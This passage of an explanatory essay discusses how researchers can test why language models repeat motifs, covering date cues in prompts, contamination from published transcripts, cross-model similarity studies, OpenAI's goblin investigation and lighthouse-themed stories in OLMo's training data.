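In December 2023, ChatGPT users complained that it had become lazy, and some wondered whether it had learned from human writing that people slow down before the holidays. The developer Rob Lynch tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with two system prompts, one indicating that it was May and the other that it was December. In the post Willison quoted, the average length of 477 answers was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a fall of 5 per cent (p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷). Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting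 lazier over the holidays?* reported that OpenAI said the laziness was not intentional and that it was looking into a fix.

Some users had trouble reproducing Lynch's result, according to CIO Dive. A failed attempt is weak evidence against it if the sample was small. Lynch's figures imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 630, so a repeat with 80 answers for each month would miss a true difference of the size Lynch reported about 44 per cent of the time.

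The bigger weakness is that one May prompt and one December prompt can't establish a seasonal effect, because any two dates might produce different answers. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models every date in 2024 and measured their accuracy on multiple-choice questions unrelated to the date. Accuracy on the best and worst dates differed by up to 6 percentage points, but the typical correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02, so there was practically no trend over the year. Dates that helped one model were no more likely than chance to help another. The researchers measured accuracy, not length, so their results don't refute Lynch. A convincing test of the winter theory would still need many dates from each season and several tasks.

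Many chat templates insert the current date automatically, so a test repeated on another day may use a different prompt. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, measured the effect on six open models at temperature zero. Changing the date by one day switched a median 4.3 per cent of answers between right and wrong, about as many as changing the batch size did. Between two dates drawn from 2024 to 2026, the median was 6.6 per cent, and 38 to 81 per cent of answers, depending on the model, differed in at least one character. Repeated runs with the same date were identical.

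Overall accuracy changed by only about 2 percentage points between dates, since most of the switches cancelled out. Lanterns might show the same pattern, appearing in different stories on each date but in a similar number overall. Their frequency might also depend on the time of year. A hidden line giving the date as 20 December could lead a model to set its bedtime stories on snowy evenings, where lanterns are more likely to appear. A researcher who compared December with June would then find fewer lanterns in June and might mistakenly attribute the drop to an unannounced model update.

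Leaving the system prompt empty doesn't always keep the date out of the model's input. The templates for IBM's Granite and for Mistral add the date only when the researcher supplies no system prompt. Zahran and colleagues also examined eleven widely used evaluation tools and found that none fixes the date by default.

Closed models have the same problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested a pinned version of GPT-5.1 from 3 to 9 December 2025. They left the system prompt empty, but OpenAI's servers add the date to it. Accuracy varied by up to 4 per cent over the week, while two runs on the same day always scored the same. The researchers attribute the variation to the date, which is plausible given the results from open models. But they couldn't change the date on its own, so any other change OpenAI made between days could have contributed.

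With an open model, the researcher can set the date and send half the requests with a June date and half with a December date on the same afternoon. If lanterns appear more often in the December half, the date is responsible. No single date is neutral, so using several is safer than using one.

### When published outputs reach the next model

A longer wait between tests makes it more likely that temporary causes of the motif have passed. But if the second test uses a newly trained model, a longer wait also makes it more likely that the model was trained on the first test's results, which would make the two tests less independent despite the time between them.

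Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that early snapshots of the model sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a chicken company that researchers had invented for an experiment on an earlier Claude model. Transcripts from the experiment were public, and Anthropic concluded that the new model had learned the name from them in training. A tester who didn't know this might have concluded that successive Claude models shared a spontaneous interest in the company.

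The same could happen with character names. The stories that Mozo Quesada and colleagues released are full of characters called Elara and Elias, and a later model trained on them would be more likely to use those names. Training on complaints that Elara is a cliché could instead make a model less likely to use the name. So whether a published motif persists or disappears doesn't clearly show what retraining alone would have done.

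Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping the transcripts private until they have finished the second test, or by testing a later version whose training data ends before the first results came out. If they have to publish early, they can include a random string of characters in every transcript and later check whether a new model can complete it. If it can, that is strong evidence that the transcripts reached the training data, but they may have done so even if it can't, because models memorise only some of what they train on.

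### Two dates and two versions

If researchers test an old version in March and its successor in September, any difference could come from the change of version or the change of date. A better design is to test the same two pinned versions on both dates. The developer had finished training both by March, so nothing published after the first test can influence either of them.

Each time, the researcher sends the same prompts to both versions, in random order and over several days. The prompts go through the API rather than a product whose stored memory may have changed between tests. Where the software allows it, the researcher also keeps the date in the prompt the same throughout. The table shows some possible results, given as the number of stories out of 100 that contain a lantern.

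| Older version, March | Older version, September | Newer version, March | Newer version, September | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | A habit that survived retraining, or a lasting cue such as the wording of the prompts |
| 30 | 30 | 5 | 5 | Retraining weakened the habit, unless the two versions have different hidden instructions |
| 30 | 5 | 30 | 5 | A change that affected both versions, such as new hidden instructions, a different date in the prompt or an update to the researcher's own software |
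| 30 | 5 | 30 | 30 | A change that affected only the older version, such as a server fault or a silent update |

To find out whether one version changed more than the other, the researcher subtracts the newer version's change from the older version's. The result includes random error from all four samples. With 100 stories in each sample and lantern rates of around 20 per cent, the two changes would have to differ by about 16 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With 400 stories in each, a difference of about 8 points would be enough, provided that the stories came from enough different prompts.

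If both versions show the same drop, the researcher can put the March date back into the prompt and rerun the September test. If the lanterns return, the date was the cause. If they don't, the researcher can next compare the software and any system prompts the provider has published.

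## Comparing models from different developers

Researchers send the same requests to models from several developers to find out whether the models share a motif. Repeating a test on one company's models can show whether the motif lasts, but only among that company's models.

If only one developer's models produce the motif, the cause is probably specific to that developer, such as a hidden instruction, a cautious sampling setting or a reward like the one that made ChatGPT mention goblins more often. If every developer's models produce it, the cause could be shared training text, similar training methods, a common human habit or the request itself. When different models were asked to describe their own state, for example, many of the adjectives they chose had appeared in the request.

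Researchers have to prompt each model separately, because models that talk to each other pick up each other's habits, as happened in the debates between different models.

### A hundred requests and 25 models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how alike models' answers are when a request has no single right answer. The researchers collected 26,070 such requests from real chatbot conversations and used 100 in the main experiment. Examples include requests for a social media page's motto, a tip for managing co-workers and the first verse of a wedding vow. The researchers tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail, mostly the largest or strongest in their families. Each model answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9.

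The researchers used cosine similarity to measure how close pairs of answers were in meaning, then averaged it across all pairs of the 50 answers each model gave to each request. This average was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases for the 25 main models and in about 70 per cent for the full set. Answers from the smallest models were less alike. For one Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the figure was 20 per cent, though some of that variety may come from off-topic answers.

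Sampling settings meant to produce more varied output reduced the similarity only a little. The researchers raised the temperature to 2.0 and used min-p sampling, which here discarded any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. The average similarity still exceeded 0.8 in 61 per cent of cases.

Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for pairs of the main models. The table gives the figures for three of them.

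| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Each model resembles itself most, but it doesn't always resemble models from the same company more than models from other companies. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o was slightly more similar to DeepSeek-V3 (0.81) than to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo (0.79).

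To measure how much the models' answers overlap, the researchers took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. It would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable, and one if each model's answers were distinct from the others'. The result is evidence of substantial overlap, but the models are far from interchangeable.

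The similarity scores need a better baseline. Random pairs of answers from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most such pairs answer different requests, and any two answers about the same car will be more alike than an answer about a car and a wedding vow. Jiang and colleagues accept that this range is only a guide to the scale. Two answers about the Nissan R390 scored 0.855 because both are fluent summaries of a Nissan sports car, even though one describes a rally car with a six-cylinder engine and the other a Le Mans racer with a V8.

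Models can also share a phrase partly because the prompt supplied some of its words. When asked to advertise slim iPhone cases with bold designs, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". The prompt contained "iPhone" and "bold" but not "elevate" or "eye-catching", so the latter two are better evidence of a shared habit.

### Time as a river

One request was for a metaphor about time. When Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 answers from the 25 models in two dimensions, they saw two main clusters, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. Such a plot can hide smaller groups, and the researchers acknowledge that this division may be too simple.

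Similarity scores are a poor way to count how often models call time a river. Two answers that both used this metaphor scored 0.689, only slightly higher than the 0.663 for a pair in which one called time a river and the other called it a tapestry. Researchers studying this motif should define what counts as a river metaphor and have coders look for it, as they would for lanterns.

Because the experiment used only one request, it can't show whether all 25 models favour rivers or whether that request's wording leads any model to rivers. Models may also respond differently to a new wording, so researchers have to vary both the wording and the model in the same experiment.

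In a further experiment, the researchers tested how much rewording a request changes the answers. They had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each of 30 requests and gave all 150 versions to 42 models, with 20 answers per version. Answers to the same version had an average similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.781 for answers to an original and its paraphrases, so rewording made little difference overall.

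The printed examples include all five versions of the request about time, from "Write a metaphor involving time" to "Generate a metaphor that features time". Llama 3.1 8B wrote about a river for all five, and a much larger Qwen model also wrote about rivers. The examples show that the river doesn't depend on the verb "write", but they don't show how often such repetition happens, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

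The motif could still depend on the rest of the request, because all five versions ask for a metaphor and mention time. Researchers could test more widely by asking the model what growing old is like, or by having it finish a sentence that begins "The years". Format can matter too, since removing the chat template brought mirrors and currencies into the metaphors that Kwon and Zou collected.

People may also habitually compare time to a river. Marcus Aurelius did so in the second century, and many writers have since. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of the models' answers but did not ask people to answer the requests themselves. Without human answers for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much more often models use the river metaphor than people do.

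### Light, twilight and dust motes

A much larger experiment varied both the prompts and the models. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects, which gave 3,720 assignments such as a haiku about incarceration. Nineteen models each turned every assignment into a prompt. Sixteen models from the Qwen, Llama, Ministral, Gemma, OLMo and GPT-OSS families then answered all 70,680 prompts, producing over 1.1 million poems.

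Every model used "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems. Other words were common in only one model family. "Plea", for example, appeared in 26 to 53 per cent of Gemma's poems, depending on the model's size, but in no more than 2 per cent of any other model's. A researcher who tested only Gemma would find both words common and could not tell which one other models also use often.

The openings followed a similar pattern. Ministral models began 16.8 per cent of their poems with "in twilight's hush", and GPT-OSS began 7.9 per cent with "in the hush". Gemma often opened with dust motes. Only Gemma used its most frequent openings, but at least two families used each of the other frequent ones. Because each model wrote about 70,000 poems, a handful from a second family would be enough for an opening to count as shared.

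The titles are more informative, since the prompts did not ask for any. Fourteen of the 16 models gave at least one poem the title "The Weaver's Thread", which recalls the weaver among the metaphors for time. It appeared 953 times. Only three models used "Static Bloom", and Gemma 3 27B wrote 337 of its 482 uses. However, these counts favour models that often add titles, and the Ministral models titled at least three quarters of their poems.

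The request also had a large influence. Matthews and Hamilton measured how many content words two poems on the same subject and in the same form have in common:

J = number of words in both poems / number of words in either poem

Each word counts once per poem. If two poems have 20 different content words each and share five, their Jaccard similarity (J) is 5/35, or 0.14. The average J was 0.159 for haiku and 0.082 for couplets, while the averages for individual models ranged from 0.096 to 0.148. Poetic form therefore affected word overlap at least as much as the model did.

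Using 19 models to write the prompts makes the results depend less on the quirks of any single wording. Llama 3.1 8B's prompts averaged ten words, and those from the Ministral models averaged more than 60. But a long prompt can contain imagery of its own, and the models that wrote the prompts belonged to many of the same families as those that wrote the poems. If some prompts mentioned twilight, they could have introduced it into every model's poems. The prompts are public, so other researchers can search them for "twilight" and "hush". Matthews and Hamilton have not released the poems because they do not want to help models write better poetry.

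They also compared the models with 1,442 published human poems. The most common 1 per cent of content words made up 25 per cent of word uses in the human poems and 46 to 62 per cent in the models' poems, with each word counted once per poem. Some of this gap probably arises because the models' collections are larger. A larger collection contains many more rare words, so its top 1 per cent includes more words and covers more of the text. Comparing the human poems with 1,442 from each model, on the same mix of subjects, would be fairer.

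### Telling the models apart

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, found that a classifier can tell which model wrote an answer with very few mistakes, so the models have not converged completely. They gave the same varied requests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained the classifier on 10,000 of each model's answers and tested it on the remaining 1,000.

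The classifier identified the source 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It did nearly as well with four open models of similar size (96.3 per cent, compared with 25 for guessing). Accuracy fell to 59.8 per cent for four sizes of Qwen2.5, as one would expect if models from one developer share most of their training. Classifiers trained on answers to one collection of requests were 88 to 99 per cent accurate on other collections, so they had not only learned how each model handles particular questions.

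The researchers then removed information from the answers to find out what gave the models away.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy for the five chat models |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bold type | 73.1% |
| Answers that another model had paraphrased | 91.4% |
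| Answers that another model had translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summaries by another model | 58.1% |

Word choice alone was nearly enough for the classifier to identify the model. ChatGPT used "certainly", "such as" and "overall" more often, while Claude used "according to" and "based on" more often. But the classifier also worked on Chinese translations, which contain none of those English words, so the models must also differ in content or organisation, such as how much detail they give.

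The researchers also tried to tell apart answers that one Llama model had written under different sampling methods. Their best accuracy was 59.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Different default sampling settings are therefore unlikely to explain the 97 per cent, though they could still change how often a particular motif appears.

These results are compatible with the shared rivers because a classifier can combine many small clues to tell similar models apart. Suppose two models both call time a river in 80 per cent of their answers, but 100 other features, such as opening with "certainly", each appear in 60 per cent of one model's answers and 40 per cent of the other's. If the features are independent, counting how many appear in an answer identifies which model wrote it about 98 per cent of the time. The river doesn't help with the identification, and a reader interested only in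 that metaphor may be unable to tell the two models apart.

Researchers therefore have to count the motif itself in each model's output, because high classifier accuracy is poor evidence that a particular motif is specific to one developer's models, and high average similarity is poor evidence that all developers' models share it.

### Why five brands are not five independent witnesses

Suppose the lantern user gets similar results from five companies' models. Sun and colleagues note that training sets overlap heavily and often include Common Crawl (a huge public archive of web pages), Wikipedia and the programming site Stack Overflow. The five results are therefore not fully independent confirmations. If an often-copied story puts a lantern in a child's hand, all five models may have learned from it.

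Some models with different names also start from the same weights. The Allen Institute for AI built Tulu 3 70B, one of the 25 main models in *Artificial Hivemind*, on Meta's Llama 3.1. Finding a motif in both Tulu and Llama may mean only that it survived the institute's further training.

Similar human preferences could also push separate models in the same direction. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores correlated less with people's ratings among answers of similar quality. They suggest that training on such scores makes a model overvalue one of several equally good answers. This could plausibly produce a shared motif, but correlations usually fall when the answers being compared differ less,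 which explains some of the drop. The study also did not test whether different companies' reward models favour the same answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides direct evidence that models make the same mistakes. It measured how often two models agreed when both were wrong, using one collection of 349 models and another of 71. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would pick the same one a third of the time. Two Llama models gave the same answer to 97 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one was the other with vision added. Agreement was also higher between models with the same developer, the same architecture or similar sizes. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, so testing only the leading products may give a researcher less independent evidence than testing a more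 varied selection.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests shared training data, similar use of human feedback and similar architecture as causes, but does not test them. These correlations overstate how much the models' faults have in common, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who both correctly gave a 70 per cent chance to events that happen 70 per cent of the time would have perfectly correlated errors.

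Neither study measured motifs. Models could share mistakes about facts but have different favourite names, as Gemma's near-exclusive use of Tiber suggests.

### Habits that pass through generated text

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and Sun and colleagues tested whether this passes on a model's habits. They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which come from different companies, on the same dialogues generated by ChatGPT. This made the two models much harder to distinguish. A classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5 per cent to 59.8 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

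In the reverse experiment, the researchers trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5 7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's answers to the same requests. A classifier told the two copies apart 98.9 per cent of the time. Since both copies started with the same weights, the difference almost certainly came from the answers used to train them.

The second result does not by itself show that each copy resembled its teacher. Researchers could test that directly by training a classifier on the teachers' own answers and checking whether it labels the Llama-taught copy's output as Llama and the Gemma-taught copy's as Gemma.

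The conditions also favoured transfer. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, had no earlier post-training, and learned to reproduce another model's complete answers. The researchers did not test a large commercial model with only a small share of generated text in its training data, and they measured overall style rather than a single motif. An occasional motif, such as a lantern, might not transfer even if frequent use of a word like "certainly" did.

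Classifiers can also suggest which models are related. Sun and colleagues left one model out of the classifier's training data, then recorded which of the other models its answers were attributed to. The classifier labelled 82.8 per cent of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's, and 76 per cent of DeepSeek's as those of Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of machine-generated text. But the classifier could choose only among the five models it was trained on, and the closest match need not be a model that the omitted one was derived from. Grok and ChatGPT could have become similar because people rewarded the same style in both.

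### How much five models are worth

Researchers can estimate the cost of shared ancestry with the same reasoning they use for repeated answers to one prompt. If n models' results all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the equivalent number of independent models is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose the lantern user tests five models and the correlation is 0.6. Then

n_eff = 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4 ≈ 1.5

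Her five models provide about as much information about language models in general as one and a half independent ones. The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption for this example. No study cited here measured this correlation for motifs, and it would vary across real pairs of models.

Adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so a thousand models with a correlation of 0.6 would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, the same as two models with a correlation of 0.2. A researcher with a limited budget should therefore look for models with different base weights, training data and post-training instead of testing every product on the market.

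The researcher could estimate ρ instead of assuming it, by choosing 50 unrelated motifs in advance and measuring how far each model's rate for each motif departs from the human rate. If the models tend to overuse and underuse the same motifs, ρ is high. The estimate would also be a finding in itself, because it would measure how similar the models' habits are.

### A grid of models and wordings

The best design is to test every model with every wording and record the results in a grid. The hypothetical figures below show how many stories out of 100 contain a lantern for each combination of model and wording. All three requests ask for a bedtime story. The first adds a child walking home at night and a warm, gentle tone, the second adds only the walk, and the third adds nothing.

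| Model | Night walk, gentle tone | Night walk | Bedtime story only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 16 | 8 | 18 |
| B | 28 | 14 | 6 | 16 |
| C | 32 | 18 | 10 | 20 |
| D | 34 | 16 | 40 | 30 |
| Average | 31 | 16 | 16 | 21 |

A *wording effect* appears as a change between columns that is similar in every row. Asking for a gentle tone raises the lantern count by 14 to 18 in all four models, whichever company trained them.

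A *model effect* appears as a difference between rows that is similar in every column. Model C produced slightly more lanterns than B under every wording, but a gap of that size in their averages would arise by chance about one time in five. If C had produced 20 more under every wording, it would have a general tendency to produce lanterns.

An *interaction* means that the effect of the wording depends on the model. Without one, each cell should be close to its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. For model D and the plain bedtime story, that is 30 + 16 − 21 = 25, but the actual count is 40. Removing the night walk halves or nearly halves the number of lanterns for models A, B and C, but more than doubles it for D. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a reversal that large.

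The night walk matters in every model, but the averages hide this because the second and third columns both average 16. D behaves like the other models whenever the request mentions the walk, so its average of 30 doesn't show a general preference for lanterns. It may have a default story that it writes when the request leaves everything open. A similar interaction appeared in the study of character names, where Qwen's repetition depended on whether the pictograms were given as words or as an image, while Gemma's did not.

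The researcher should next try several other open-ended requests, because a single phrase in the request could have caused the result in one column. She should also test another model from D's developer. If that model writes lantern stories too, the motif probably comes from something in the company's training or hidden instructions. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely specific to D.

The grid also needs a human baseline, a row for people who write stories from the same three requests without help from a model. If the motif is much less common in their stories than in the models', the models share a tendency that the requests and human writing conventions do not explain, and the next place to look is their training data.

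## Tracing a motif in training records

Counting outputs can show that a model has a habit, but not which part of its training produced it. Developers' records can help. Usage logs show when a word became more common and which users saw it, reward scores show whether training favoured answers that contained it, and the training text shows whether the model had examples to learn from. Most companies keep these records private, so outsiders have to rely on a developer's own account or study one of the few models with published training data.

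### The goblin investigation

OpenAI first checked for goblins in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. The company was looking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to add both words to the search. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so both words may still have been rare. The company did not find the numbers especially alarming.

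After GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase. This time the logs showed that creature words were especially common in responses to users who had selected the Nerdy personality. Its system prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise". The parts OpenAI has published don't mention creatures, so they may have encouraged whimsical metaphors without specifically suggesting goblins.

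Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as others, a ratio that comes from dividing each group's share of mentions (66.7 and 33.3 per cent) by its share of responses (2.5 and 97.5 per cent):

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. The argument is reasonable, but the ratio can't separate the effect of the prompt from differences between users, since people who want a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

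The next step needed records that only the developer had. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a task, a reward scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

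The comparison is between answers to the same task, so goblins appearing more often in easier tasks cannot explain the advantage. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2 per cent is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of the 21 would favour creatures about 1.3 per cent of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to arise by chance.

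But answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a dull word such as "fault" in the same answers and scoring them again. Training would have made goblins more common either way, but the result would show whether OpenAI needed to correct a bias towards one word or towards a whole style.

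During training, creature words also became more common in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where this reward did not apply. They rose by nearly the same proportion as in samples with the prompt, though not by the same absolute amount. For example, if 7.8 per cent of Nerdy answers and 0.1 per cent of other answers mentioned goblins, doubling both rates would bring them to 15.6 and 0.2 per cent. Goblins would be more common in both groups but still 78 times as common in Nerdy answers. The rise in samples without the prompt is the best evidence that the weights had changed, because neither Nerdy's wording nor the tastes of its users can explain it.

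### How the habit outlived the personality

Developers often reuse a model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became training examples, and training on them made the model more likely to mention goblins. An answer written under the Nerdy prompt could therefore affect how a model answers ordinary requests.

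When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. The company doesn't say how many examples it found, how many came from earlier models, or how many answered questions about goblins. Training on earlier models' output could plausibly have reinforced the motif, but without these counts its share of the effect is unknown.

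OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's output. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins as often as everyone else, the earlier figures imply that goblin mentions fell by about two thirds. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The company has since removed the reward and filtered training data containing creature words.

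### Testing Codex without its instruction

Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction to never talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant to the request (Willison, 2026). According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the text was in files OpenAI had published on GitHub, so outsiders could see exactly what the model was receiving.

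The instruction puts "goblin" into the context of every Codex session that uses it, so a tester has to remove the instruction to find out whether the motif comes from the model. OpenAI published a command that does this by deleting every line of the instructions that contains "goblins". The command also deletes anything else on those lines, so a careful tester would compare the original and edited instructions before starting.

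The LessWrong post *goblin mode 24 hours later* shows how much the Codex system prompt can change an answer. Its author asked five GPT models several short questions through the API, each ten times without a system prompt and ten times with the Codex prompt. Asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without the prompt and "good" all ten times with it. Asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times without the prompt and never with it. The Codex prompt contains many instructions besides the line about goblins, so only a test with that line deleted could show whether it was responsible.

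The author also asked what the models would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Without the Codex prompt, only two of 50 answers mentioned goblins, neither from GPT-5.5. The author took the results as evidence against an origin in training, because a trained habit should have shown up. But a model that mentions goblins in as many as 26 per cent of its answers could plausibly produce none in ten, and a one-word answer can't contain the kind of metaphor in which OpenAI's staff had noticed the creatures.

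Some outside evidence supports a tendency in the model itself. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports, without giving counts, that LMArena, a site where people vote on answers from anonymous models, saw GPT-5.5 use words such as "gremlin" and "troll" more often, although LMArena had given it no instruction about them.

### A company's audit of its own data

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the central steps of the investigation, because the company chose which figures to release and has not published the logs, rewards or fine-tuning examples. An outside auditor would want the number of goblins per million responses for each model, how much more reward answers mentioning goblins received in each dataset, and the same analysis for ordinary words. If answers containing "kettle" also received more reward in three quarters of datasets, the result for goblins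 would look much less unusual.

The search began with words that employees had found funny, so equally strong habits that nobody noticed may have gone unexamined. OpenAI reduced this problem by also searching for other creatures. Its explanation is good because the separate pieces of evidence are consistent, and it is more credible because OpenAI attributes the motif to its own training rather than to users. However, outsiders cannot verify the most important numbers.

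### Elias, Elara and the lighthouse

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for OLMo 3, so anyone can search it. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) searched it for the source of a motif in fiction. They sent each of five nearly identical requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model.

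Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 words. Three were names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven were occupations such as keeper, clockmaker and librarian, and the last was "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2 per cent of the stories. Claude gave 56 per cent of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno chose the words because they were common in these stories, so they were bound to be somewhat rarer elsewhere, but that can't explain the size of the gap. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories and 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 recent English novels. Of 272,600 stories people posted to a Reddit writing forum, 235 contained a lighthouse, fewer than one in a thousand. Those writers were answering more specific prompts, though, so stories by people told only to write a story would be a closer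 baseline.

The abstract reports little difference between the models, which is roughly true of the lighthouse, which all four used heavily, but not of the names. Gemini wrote "Elias" about 10,750 times per million words and Claude about nine. "Mara" appeared mainly in GPT's stories and "Elara" in OLMo's. Hamilton and Mimno could search only OLMo's training data, so the useful comparison is between that data and OLMo's own stories. The table gives uses per million words.

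| Word | Published novels | Fiction in OLMo's pretraining data | Stories in OLMo's post-training data | Stories written by OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| Lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

All four words are more common in the post-training stories than in the novels, and even more common in OLMo's writing. The increase from the post-training stories to OLMo's writing ranges from about fourfold for "Mara" to 194-fold for "lighthouse".

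### What the 3,053 stories are

Hamilton and Mimno used a word search to find 3,053 post-training stories, out of 78,958, that contain any of the 11 words. A story about a baker counts even if it has no Elias and no lighthouse. They did not retrain the model without these stories. Mozo Quesada and colleagues, in their study of character names, cite this work as having traced the Elias and lighthouse pattern to the 3,053 stories and call it an "end-to-end attribution", which the original paper does not establish.

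They write that the pattern's dominance "cannot be explained by prevalence in pre- or post-training data", since the matching stories make up only 3.8 per cent of the post-training stories. But they also write that OLMo "learns Core vocabulary from 3,053 examples", which sounds like a causal finding and may have encouraged the later description. The search identified a possible source. (Their counts for the separate training stages add up to 3,010, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect the argument.)

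Those counts may show where in training the pattern grew. The words appeared in 3.0 per cent of stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0 per cent of those used for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 10.9 per cent of those used for reinforcement learning. However, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected answers, training on the pairs would do little to make the model favour them. The data are public, so a simple next step would be to count both, as OpenAI did when it compared answers with and without goblins.

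The overall rate of 3.8 per cent may also be the wrong one for open requests, such as a request for "a story". Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about games, cartoons and Japanese media, and some of it contains adult content, none of which an open request asks for. If, for example, 2,000 of the stories answered open requests and 1,000 of those contained one of the words, the rate for open requests would be 50 per cent, even with an overall rate below 4 per cent. Hamilton and Mimno found that lighthouse stories were concentrated among generic fiction but did not dominate any topic, which makes such an extreme split less likely. They did not report the rate by type of request.

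They suggest that models learn during post-training to avoid copyrighted characters and adult material, which leaves gentle stories about lighthouse keepers. They leave testing this to future work.

### Copying and amplifying

When a model repeats a motif from memorised text, it reproduces whole stretches of the wording. A motif can also recur because training strengthened a preference that was initially rare. In that case, the model should use the same image, such as a lighthouse, in newly written sentences.

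Models copy text even under ordinary conditions. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2025), Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave 3,696 everyday writing prompts to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. They searched the answers for strings of at least 50 characters that appeared verbatim in ten terabytes of web text. They discounted overlaps with the prompt, since the user had supplied those words. On average, 8 to 15 per cent of the models' text belonged to these matching strings.

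Many of these matches are stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Long matches were much rarer, with about 2.5 per cent of answers containing one of 100 characters and about 0.01 per cent containing one of 1,000. The longest are hard to explain by chance. For example, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes.

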